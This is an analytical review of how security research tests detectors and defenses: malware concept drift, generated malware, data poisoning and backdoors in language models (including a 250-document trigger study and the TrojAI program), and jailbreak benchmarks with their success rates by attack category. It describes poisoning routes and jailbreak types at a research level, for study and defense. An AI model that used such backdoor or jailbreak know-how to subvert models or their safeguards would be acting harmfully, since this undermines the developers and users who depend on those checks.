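Here *s*₁ is the detector's score (its F1, for example) in the first test month, *s*₂ its score in the second, and so on up to month *N*. The first and last months get half weight, which is the same as averaging each pair of neighboring months and then averaging the results. A detector that never makes a mistake gets 1.

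Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months. The neighboring pairs average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean of those averages is the detector's AUT, 0.6. Another detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT. The first detector is better for a team that retrains every two months, but the steady one is better for a team that never retrains.

Over 24 months in the study, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months. Researchers still use the three rules and the AUT measure, for example in *DRMD* (2025), which trains a malware detector by reinforcement learning.

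### Newer malware

The apps in that study are now about ten years old or older. For the more recent *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, most of them Windows programs, that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a standard detector based on decision trees, without any tuning, on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last twelve. It caught 94.48% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files.

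They also tested the detector on two harder groups. One contains the test files from 75 families absent from the training data. The other, which they call the challenge set, contains files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first and that at least five unrelated products detected a month or more later. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall.

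| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of the test | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9971 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.8992 |
| Missed at first by all antivirus products | 6,315 | 2% | 0.5722 |

The scores don't establish Joyce and colleagues' conclusion that the detector clearly does worse on new families, though it may well do so. Precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, depends on how much malware the test contains. The detector ordinarily catches 94.48% of malware and flags 1% of harmless files. At those rates, about 99% of the files it flags in the full test set are malicious. With only 2,709 malicious files and 303,000 harmless ones, it would flag about 2,560 malicious files and 3,030 harmless ones, for a precision of 46%. Precision would therefore drop even if the new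 families were no harder to detect than the old ones.

The challenge set is clearly harder than the new families. The detector scores far lower on it, even though the challenge files make up a larger share of their test than the new families do of theirs, which should raise the score. This shows that malware that got past other products often gets past this detector too, whatever its age. The result doesn't measure decay over time, because the challenge files come from all 64 weeks, including the weeks used for training.

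Twelve weeks is also a short time for malware to change, and shorter than the 100-day lag that Raff and Kapoor mention. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) covered a much longer period. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them, without retraining, on apps up to 2025. The detector that did best on held-out apps from the training years had an F1 of 0.97 on those apps, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with large variation around the later averages. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% to 51% and then 64%, while the share of harmless apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. The drop in F1 therefore came from missed malware, not false alarms.

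The Windows and Android results are compatible, because a detector can do well on malware that appears a month after its training data but not on malware that appears years later. Developers usually retrain detectors on new samples labeled by experts. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models, calls this effective but slow and costly. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the Android study, finds that even retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

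### Generators judged by resemblance

Generated samples would be an easier remedy if they covered malware that hasn't appeared yet. Studies that judge a generator by how closely its output resembles known samples give little evidence of whether that output also covers future malware.

*PHANTOM* (Al-Karaki, Khan and Al Athamneh, 2025) presents such a generator for network traffic records. Its "real" data also came from a program, which gave harmless traffic and each of four kinds of attack its own statistical pattern. A detector trained on the "real" data scored a perfect F1 of 1.0000, as did one trained on both the "real" data and PHANTOM's output. One trained only on PHANTOM's output scored 0.9792. Because the score was already perfect without generated data, the experiment could not show that adding them helps.

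Despite scoring 0.9792, the detector trained on generated data caught none of the 200 test examples of the rarest attack. These were only 1% of the test, so its overall accuracy was still 98%. Al-Karaki and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that rare attacks often pose the greatest risk.

The PHANTOM paper also reports the distance from each generated record to its nearest neighbor, with a minimum of 0.3963 and an average of 0.5798, and takes this as a sign of diversity. According to the graph's caption, the neighbors are other generated records, although the paper's formula compares two different sets. If the caption is right, the distances show that PHANTOM doesn't repeat itself, but not how far its output is from known attacks. The paper says that this diversity will make detectors more robust against novel attacks, but no experiment tests that, because every test record belonged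 to one of the same five classes.

Bao, Trousil and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI*, started with about 40,000 real malware samples from 25 families. They generated feature vectors, or lists of features, and used them to train a classifier that names a sample's family. Adding generated vectors where the classifier was weak raised its F1 score from 0.87 to 0.951. The researchers mention possible benefits against unknown attacks but tested only the 25 known families.

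The scores conflict even as measures of resemblance. The best generator's vectors were almost as close to the real ones, by median cosine similarity, as the real ones were to each other. But simple classifiers could tell generated vectors from real ones, with an F1 of 0.79 to 0.99 in the four families reported, where 0.5 would mean they couldn't tell them apart.

A bigger concern is that Bao and colleagues fitted a separate feature-extraction model to each family, so the features may reveal which family a sample belongs to. That may be why two of the three classifiers scored a perfect 1.0, which left no room for improvement. Nobody could compute these features for a new sample, because its family is unknown.

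Better experiments of this kind still wouldn't measure coverage of new malware. Suppose a family's known samples form two clusters in feature space and next year's samples will form a third. A generator that copies the known samples gets a perfect similarity score, and a detector trained on the copies does as well on known malware as one trained on the originals. Neither result depends on the third cluster. If a better generator placed some of its output there, its similarity score would be lower, because any difference from the known samples counts as an error.

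### Generators judged by evasion and by later samples

Generators of working malware are more often judged by whether their samples evade a detector. Rullo (2026) objects in *Phantomware* that evasion doesn't show whether the samples improve a detector, and measures improvement instead.

Rullo used 57 families from BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows malware from 2019 and 2020. For each family, he trained a detector on all the other families plus only five samples of the chosen one, then tested it on that family's ten latest samples. This imitates the early days of a malware campaign, when few samples are available. The detectors caught 510 of the 570 test samples, and all the misses were in 23 families. Rullo then trained the detectors further with 50 generated feature vectors for each of these families, which raised the total caught to 558.

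The retrained versions also raised more false alarms, flagging between 1% and 8% of harmless files, compared with fewer than 1% for the original detector. For a company that checks 100,000 harmless files, that means up to 8,000 false alarms instead of fewer than 1,000. Any detector catches more malware when it is set to flag more files, so some of the 48 extra detections may not be due to the quality of the generated data.

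For comparison, Rullo trained the detector on samples that eleven published methods had generated to evade it. These samples worked about as well as the Phantomware vectors, except in five families where the Phantomware vectors worked better. The evasion samples also caused more false alarms and took 655 minutes per family to generate, compared with about six for the Phantomware vectors.

Using 500 generated Phantomware vectors instead of 50 brought no further benefit. In one family, the original detector caught only one of the ten test samples. Five samples from one evasion method were enough to catch all ten, while 49 from another method raised the number only to four. Rullo concludes that diversity matters more than quantity. Ten test files per family are weak evidence for that, but the conclusion agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that quadrupling their supply of similar, infeasible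 malware examples brought no improvement.

Rullo's test addresses the right question more directly than a similarity score does, but it only partly follows the rule about age. The test samples are later than the training samples from their own family, but training samples from other families may be later than the test samples. The detector also started with five examples of each family, so the study measures protection against new variants of known families but not against new families.

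### Withholding a family

Researchers can imitate the arrival of a new family by leaving one out of the training data. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used this method to check whether generated variants of known attacks can stand in for unseen ones. The data were again network traffic, with six attack families, such as port scans and password guessing. Zaro originally planned to test novelty with generated attacks and to withhold families only as a sanity check. The generated attacks failed that check, and the failure became the subject of the paper.

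The table shows the percentage of attacks that each of four detectors caught when set to flag 1% of harmless traffic. The altered attacks are known attacks changed within limits to evade detection, and their column gives each detector's worst result. The blends mix records from two known families.

| Detector | Altered known attacks | Blends of known attacks | Withheld families, average |
|---|---|---|---|
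| Random forest | 99.7 | 94.8 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 93.4 | 40.2 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 | 90.8 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 70.6 | 22.8 |

Using the altered attacks to predict performance on new families would have produced errors of 24 to 72 percentage points. The two tree-based detectors, random forest and XGBoost, did equally well on altered attacks but very differently on withheld families, so results on altered attacks couldn't have shown which was better on new families. Blending known attacks hardly helped, although a blend resembles no single known family. In a second dataset, the errors were 16 to 68 points for the three detectors that Zaro retested.

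Most of the altered records were infeasible, meaning their numbers contradicted each other. Enforcing consistency barely changed the results, so that lack of realism doesn't explain the gap. The gap arose because the altered attacks were too close to the originals.

The averages for withheld families depend heavily on which family is withheld. All four detectors caught every distributed denial-of-service attack without having trained on any, probably because they had trained on ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which look much the same. Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random sampling and starting points. The random forest caught over 80% of withheld port scans in two of five runs and about 25% in the other three.

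Malware detection also varies across withheld families. *VOLTRON* (2025) reports that its detector caught 95.2% of the malware from withheld families but missed 7 of the 54 families entirely, all of which had few samples. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), the highest F1 score on any of 16 withheld ransomware families was 0.779.

A malware family withheld from training only approximates a future one. It already existed when the researchers assembled their data, and its creators may have used the same tools and techniques as those behind the families left in. They also didn't write it to evade the detector being tested. Family names don't reliably separate one family from another, either. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) points out that two well-known datasets contain some of the same lineages under different names,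 so a family withheld by name can remain in the training data under another.

These problems make a detector look better than it is, but withholding families can also make it look worse. Real defenders have already seen port scans, and the next new attack may well resemble something familiar more than port scans resemble the other five families. A stricter design combines withholding with dates by testing on samples from families that first appeared after the cut-off. *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of Android malware, separates later samples in this way and finds that the new families remain difficult.

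### Most new malware is a variant of old malware

One argument for imitating existing malware is that entirely new families are rare, so a generator that produces plausible variants would cover most future malware. *Machine Learning for Malware Evolution Detection* (2021) notes that malware authors regularly modify programs that have already worked.

The figures from Joyce and colleagues support this. Only 0.9% of the malicious files in their test set came from the 75 new families, while twelve families accounted for 34% of the malware in their training and test sets. The 0.9% is a minimum because it excludes new families with fewer than ten test files, and about 16% of the malware has no family label.

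The share of new families should grow as the training data get older, though, since every family that appears after the cut-off counts as new. Even a small share can cause much of the harm. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 malicious files come from new families, and a detector misses 30 of those and 27 of the other 900. New families make up a tenth of the malware but more than half of the files the detector misses.

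The Android data from Haque and colleagues are harder to interpret because about 150,000 samples, roughly 40% of the malware, have no family label. These samples could be one-off programs, which would count against the reply, or variants that the labeling software failed to recognize.

Variants can also be hard to catch. All 60 samples that Rullo's detector missed came from families in its training data, which included only five examples of each. Imitation seems most useful in cases like this, where the family is known but there are few samples.

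All these counts probably understate how much malware is new, because researchers rely on existing antivirus products to identify malware. Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless if no product detects it when it is rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared. Malware so unusual that every product still missed it would therefore be labeled harmless, and a detector that flagged it would be marked wrong.

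## Data poisoning, where few real attacks exist to imitate

Researchers who study data poisoning have hardly any real attacks to work with, whereas malware researchers can collect millions and sort them by date. Data poisoning researchers therefore can't check whether a generated attack resembles real ones, or whether a set of attacks has a representative mix. In this field, "realistic" instead describes the threat model. An attack counts as realistic if the attacker controls a believable amount of training data and knows no more about the victim's system than an outsider could find out.

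### The public record

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known cases. It is the final report of TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019 to find backdoors, or trojans, in AI models. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that only a trigger activates.

Most of the public cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. Attackers have uploaded models containing malicious code to a public repository, and spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam. An intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. Of these, the spam campaigns come closest to data poisoning. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in real attacks, but warn that this doesn't guarantee safety. *Poisoning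 Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports no known real attack that poisoned a web-scale dataset.

Few real data poisoning attacks are on record. This may be because attackers rarely attempt them, or because victims rarely notice them, since a model with a backdoor behaves normally in ordinary tests.

### Attacks that depended on laboratory conditions

Few real poisoning attacks are known, but the 28 organizations in one survey feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues cite this survey in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). To find out how much the published attacks justified this fear, they reproduced four attacks on image classifiers under roughly the original conditions, then changed one condition at a time.

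The feature collision and convex polytope attacks make a model mislabel one particular image. The other two, clean-label backdoor and hidden-trigger backdoor, make it mislabel any image of a certain class that carries the trigger. Each percentage in the table is an attack's success rate over 100 trials with randomly chosen images.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
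|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Common training methods | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Common type of network | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pre-training on separate data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

(The 88 in the third row and the 86 in the last are unchanged because those attacks already met the condition. For convex polytope under common training methods, the paper's text gives 19% and its appendix 12%.)

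None of these conditions is a special defense. "Common training methods" means methods such as randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which developers do to make a classifier more accurate. The original papers assumed a victim who trains in an unusual way, and the attacks mostly failed against victims who train normally. The attacks that targeted a single image also depended on that exact image. When the researchers flipped it horizontally, feature collision worked 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to miss a particular car can't count on the car looking the way it did in one photograph.

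The attackers in most of these tests didn't adapt to the new conditions, so the results don't show that poisoning is impractical. In the last row, for example, the researchers prepared poisoned images for one network and tested them on another. In a separate experiment, with 100 poisoned images among 2,500, feature collision worked on unfamiliar networks 5% of the time, but this rose to 33% when the attacker had prepared the images for several networks.

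Newer attacks also succeeded more often. On a standardized test that trained networks from scratch, the four older attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time on one image collection and 32% on another. Another newer attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 85% and 100% of the time in tests where the victim built on a pre-trained network that the attacker knew, but only about 10% of the time when the attacker didn't know the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many published methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones should concern practitioners. A tester who had imitated only the older attacks would have missed the recent ones.

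### A quarter of a billion phones

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to the server. The server sends the current model to some of the devices, each computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. Google uses this method for Gboard, its phone keyboard. The server can't see the data, so an attacker who controls a device can use false data for training or send a false update.

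*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier studies gave the attacker too many devices. The most advanced attacks assumed control of up to 25% of participants, and some defenses assumed up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's price of roughly $25 per phone, buying them would cost over $6 billion. Someone who had instead broken into that many phones could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

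The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, propose much lower limits, based on surveys and conversations with experts. An attacker who only feeds false data to devices might control 0.1% of them, or a million phones in Gboard's case. An attacker who sends false updates has to break into each device and might control 0.01%, or 100,000 phones. The table shows the accuracy of models trained under these limits with no defense, when the attacker aimed to lower accuracy in general.

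| Data | No attack | False data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That seems fair for false data, but false updates lowered the Purchase model's accuracy by nine points, and they say elsewhere that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a commercial service. The FEMNIST row is also uncertain, because the table gives losses of two points from false data and ten from false updates, while a later passage gives about five and two.

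The results without a defense also depend on how many devices the server picks in each round of training, which was 25 to 50 in the simulations. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50 at random, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised device. But production systems may pick up to 5,000, according to the paper, and then about 39% of rounds would include one. The researchers themselves say that a single false update can stop an undefended model from learning further. They also score each model by the best accuracy it reached at any point in training, which could hide a later collapse.

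The case is much stronger for systems with a defense. Capping the size of each device's update kept the loss to about one point or less under the proposed limits on the attacker, and in most settings even when the attacker controlled 1% of devices. This defense did about as well as more elaborate ones that need far more computation. An engineer who had planned for an attacker controlling a quarter of all phones might have chosen one of those and gained nothing.

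The study covers only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy unchanged, so these results are of little use for estimating how many devices an attacker would need to plant one.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the threat models in research with how organizations use AI. Earlier surveys had found that practitioners had low to medium concern about attacks, and the paper suggests this may be justified because they give outsiders little access to their models. Limited access is less reassuring for poisoning than for other attacks, because a poisoner needs access to the training data. A company that keeps its model private may still have trained it on text that anyone could have put on the web.

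### When the cautious assumption is wrong

Researchers can also underestimate an attacker. To estimate how much of a dataset one website owner might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten kinds of object. No source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any object, and the top source usually supplied fewer than ten. An attacker limited to a single website could therefore poison very little of a dataset collected this way.

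*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* shows two other ways to poison datasets collected from the web. Partly for legal and privacy reasons, developers download the contents of many such datasets from the original sites instead of using a fixed copy. Some of those sites may have changed owners since the dataset was compiled, and a new owner can change what developers download. Other datasets include snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, and a malicious edit can end up in the snapshot even if moderators soon remove it. The paper examined ten popular datasets and found both attacks feasible. It also proposes defenses, such as checking that downloaded content hasn't changed and waiting before including new edits in a snapshot.

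An attacker using the second route could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, according to an estimate cited in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That would be about 0.27% of DOLMA, a typical dataset for training language models, which is more than the 0.1% that earlier experiments had needed.

Souly and colleagues argue that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage requires more poisoned documents, which makes the attack seem less practical as models grow. The team tested whether poisoning a larger model does require more documents.

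The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about twenty training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and trained additional models at the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

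The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The following table shows how far off it would have been to assume that an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

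| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share of the training data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents in a 0.0035% share | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents in a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

A tester who took the 0.1% poisoning rate from earlier work would conclude that poisoning the largest model requires 155,000 documents, and might dismiss the attack as unrealistic, but 250 were enough in the experiment. Scaling up from the share that was enough for the smallest model would also have overestimated the number for the largest, by a factor of more than twenty. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training data.

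Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether the poisoned share was 0.1% or 5%. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

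The number of poisoned examples doesn't determine success for every attack, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. Success rose from 6% to 92% for the clean-label backdoor but fell from 100% to 26% for convex polytope. The finding about 250 documents applies to a few simple backdoors in language models, and a different attack or a more complicated behavior might follow another rule.

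Souly and colleagues didn't show a complete attack either. They put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves and didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

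Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. A 2024 study, described in a 2026 review by Reese and colleagues, found that poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of four kinds of backdoor to persist measurably. The exception was a backdoor for jailbreaking the model. The backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish persisted at 0.001%, which is about six times the share that 250 documents make up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. None of these studies shows that 250 documents can leave a lasting backdoor in a finished assistant of that size.

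### Detectors tested on manufactured backdoors

TrojAI had to make its own attacks because it had no collection of real ones. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks included labeling images, answering questions, playing simple games and detecting malware. For the PDF malware detectors, the evaluators kept only poisoned samples that could correspond to a valid file. The research teams had to write programs to examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a backdoor.

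The program ran in rounds, each with a new set of models. The evaluators published some of the models so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept a test set on computers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where teams could submit a detector about every twelve hours but never see the test models. Repeated submissions might let a team fit its detector to the test set, so the evaluators kept another holdout set to check for this. In early rounds they published 1,000 or more models. Later they published far fewer, in some cases one clean and one poisoned model, because a real buyer wouldn't have a thousand labeled examples.

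For one image round, Reese and colleagues compared detectors' scores on the published, test and holdout models. Detectors often did better on the published models than on the other two sets, but not much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams hadn't fitted their detectors to the hidden tests. But the holdout models came from the same process as the test models, so a good score on them doesn't show how a detector would do on a different kind of backdoor.

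The evaluators came closer to testing that by running detectors from each of three successive image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the third round, which it was built for, and poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's third-round entries also handled the second round, but none handled the fourth. After working on the fourth round, that team had detectors that did well on the second and fourth and reasonably on the third. Experience with more kinds of model seems to have helped that team, though another team's fourth-round detector did poorly on both earlier rounds. Since the rounds differed in several ways at once, these results can't show how much of the difficulty came from the backdoors themselves.

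A later experiment tested the detectors on poisoned models that the evaluators had rejected because their backdoors did not work reliably enough. An attacker might accept a weak backdoor if many people use the model or if the trigger can appear many times.

Detection was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector finds a random poisoned model more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Weaker backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05 for question-answering models, but they had a much larger effect for large language models. The four best detectors for large language models had all scored 1 on the official test, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. On models with weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to 0.5.

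The official language-model test had only twelve models, and the evaluators found only twelve with suitably weak backdoors, so the exact scores don't mean much. The perfect scores were also misleading because the test's makers had, for sensible reasons, left out the backdoors that might have been harder to find. The backdoors in that round used fixed phrases as both triggers and responses, which is about as simple as a language-model backdoor gets.

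The way the evaluators inserted backdoors could also make them easier to detect. Training a large language model from scratch would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned existing ones. Models fine-tuned from the same original stay similar to it, so a detector can look for suspicious differences. This setup is realistic if the attacker downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it again, which is one threat the program was meant to address. It is less realistic for the attack Souly and colleagues studied, in which the poison is in the original training data and there may be no clean model to compare with.

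Reese and colleagues conclude that two approaches to detection are useful. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, which is fast but works less well on large models. The other searches for an input that acts as a trigger, which takes more compute but was arguably the most successful approach in the program. Detectors built for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text. Within a domain, they were very sensitive to details like how long a model had trained and what its trigger looked like. Some clean models also set off false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that looked like backdoors.

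They consider removing backdoors without harming the model an unsolved problem, and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete because today's language models are so large and newer triggers so subtle. They also acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the program did only limited work on advanced ones. The largest models the program built had about nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

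The program also tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used AI systems. This is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because the detectors were trained on backdoors that researchers made, and some performed poorly when the researchers slightly changed how they made them.

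## Benchmarks of known attacks, and what live attackers did

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are much easier to collect than poisoning attacks. Researchers and practitioners publish them, and contests have produced hundreds of thousands more, so a tester can build a benchmark without inventing any attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, deliberately took all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than developing its own.

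### Known attacks at their strongest settings

The attacker in this benchmark sends one text prompt and knows nothing about the system's internals. The attacker doesn't get a second attempt that builds on the first, so the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

MLCommons chose its attacks using a taxonomy that sorts jailbreaks by how they work, into eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms. Each attack is classified by its dominant mechanism. The team implemented twelve attacks, with at least one in each category, but excluded one from the analysis because of a limitation in the automated judge. That attack was the only one in its category, so the remaining eleven cover seven categories and at most eleven of the seventeen mechanisms, or 65%.

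Many published attacks have adjustable settings, so the team tried a range of documented settings on about fifteen practice requests and three models, and kept those that worked best. The benchmark therefore imitates known techniques but is probably harsher than a random sample of known jailbreaks.

One of those three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the systems tested, and it had helped write the prompts for one of the attacks. Maple and colleagues noticed this only after running the tests. They calculate the most that this attack could have distorted the model's result. Let *R* be the share of unsafe responses across all eleven attacks, and suppose the suspect attack succeeded every time. The average for the other ten would then be

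$$\frac{11R - 1}{10} = R - \frac{1-R}{10}$$

If *R* were 40%, for example, removing the attack would lower it by at most six percentage points. But this limit doesn't account for how the team chose the settings for every attack, which was partly by how well they worked on this same model.

The harmful requests came from AILuminate, MLCommons's existing safety benchmark, which has a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. The team ran these on twelve systems and kept the ones that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had responded safely, and two reviewers picked 24 from the top 75 in each of eleven hazard categories, for 264 in all. This procedure favors requests that most systems refuse, so that there are refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. It also means the results without jailbreaks don't estimate how often these systems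 fail on harmful requests in general.

All eight systems tested are open-weight models, which anyone can download. MLCommons picked them by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. Three have 31 billion parameters or fewer, and five are larger. Leaving out closed models let MLCommons control what happened to its prompts, but it also excluded the strongest commercial systems.

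### The Resilience Gap

Each system received every request in its plain form and again as a jailbreak. An automated judge built from language models then decided whether each response violated MLCommons's safety standard. For most hazards, a response violates the standard if it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable or gives actionable help with it. The main result, the Resilience Gap, is

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

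where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the standard. Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share of safe responses therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 points.

This average combines very different results from the small and large systems. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points. All eight systems count about equally in the average, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero, and the three smaller ones account for essentially all of the measured decline in safety. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the size classes preliminary because they tested so few systems.

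The gap also differs by hazard, mostly because the systems differed in how they handled the plain requests. The table shows six of the eleven hazards.

| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain request (%) | Unsafe, jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
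| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

Under attack, all eleven hazards fall between about 15% and 23%. Maple and colleagues reason that jailbreaks have the most refusals to get around in hazards where the systems almost always refuse plain requests. But the plain-request figures are based on few responses. Each hazard has only 192, from 24 requests to each of eight systems, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three responses.

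Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%. The rate was only 12.0% to 14.9% for four other categories, including encoding tricks and direct commands to ignore the rules. A benchmark with only those four would have shown an unsafe rate slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. Nobody knows how often real users try each kind of attack, so the 18.65% applies to this selection and doesn't predict the rate for a deployed system.

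### When attacks make a system look safer

Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly.

One possible reason is that a system refuses whatever looks like a jailbreak. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of plain requests. Its developer trains it to refuse anything with the familiar features of a jailbreak, and it learns to recognize 95% of the attacks in a benchmark. If it responds unsafely to 60% of the rest, its unsafe rate under attack is 3%, for a gap of −7 points. That gap would be accurate for the attacks tested but badly misleading about a new jailbreak without the familiar features, which might still work 60% of the time.

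Maple and colleagues note that a system trained this way may refuse such prompts even when the request inside is harmless. A tester could check for this by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks and counting the refusals. MLCommons says it may later test the two reasons for refusing separately.

The gap has other possible explanations. A model may fail to understand a disguised request and so give a harmless answer, which a more capable model would not do. The judge may also fail to decode a disguised response and mark it safe. The systems may be genuinely robust, but robustness alone would bring the gap to about zero, not below it. The selection of requests may also have contributed, since MLCommons kept plain requests that had already worked on at least two systems and didn't require the jailbroken versions to work on any. The published results can't distinguish among these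 explanations.

The judge's error rates add to the uncertainty. Compared with human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. It must therefore wrongly flag safe responses much less often on the benchmark than on the human-labeled set, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This means the published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. The human labels are also limited because one person alone labeled 819 of the responses. Nine people labeled the first 40 and mostly agreed on the final verdict.

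### The case for a fixed set, and the case against

A shared set of known attacks lets people compare systems. Mazeika and colleagues created HarmBench in 2024 to give researchers a common framework for comparing automated attacks and how well models refuse. Maple and colleagues note that HarmBench and its successors still differ in their requests, attacks, models and judges, so success rates from different benchmarks can't be compared.

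In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much those choices matter. They ran eight published attacks on three open-weight models, using the same fifty requests, and scored the results in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 4 of 150 when a language model graded whether the response was specific and convincing. These attacks ranked best of the eight by the first method and worst by the second. In 31 of its 50 responses, one model had merely translated the request back into English.

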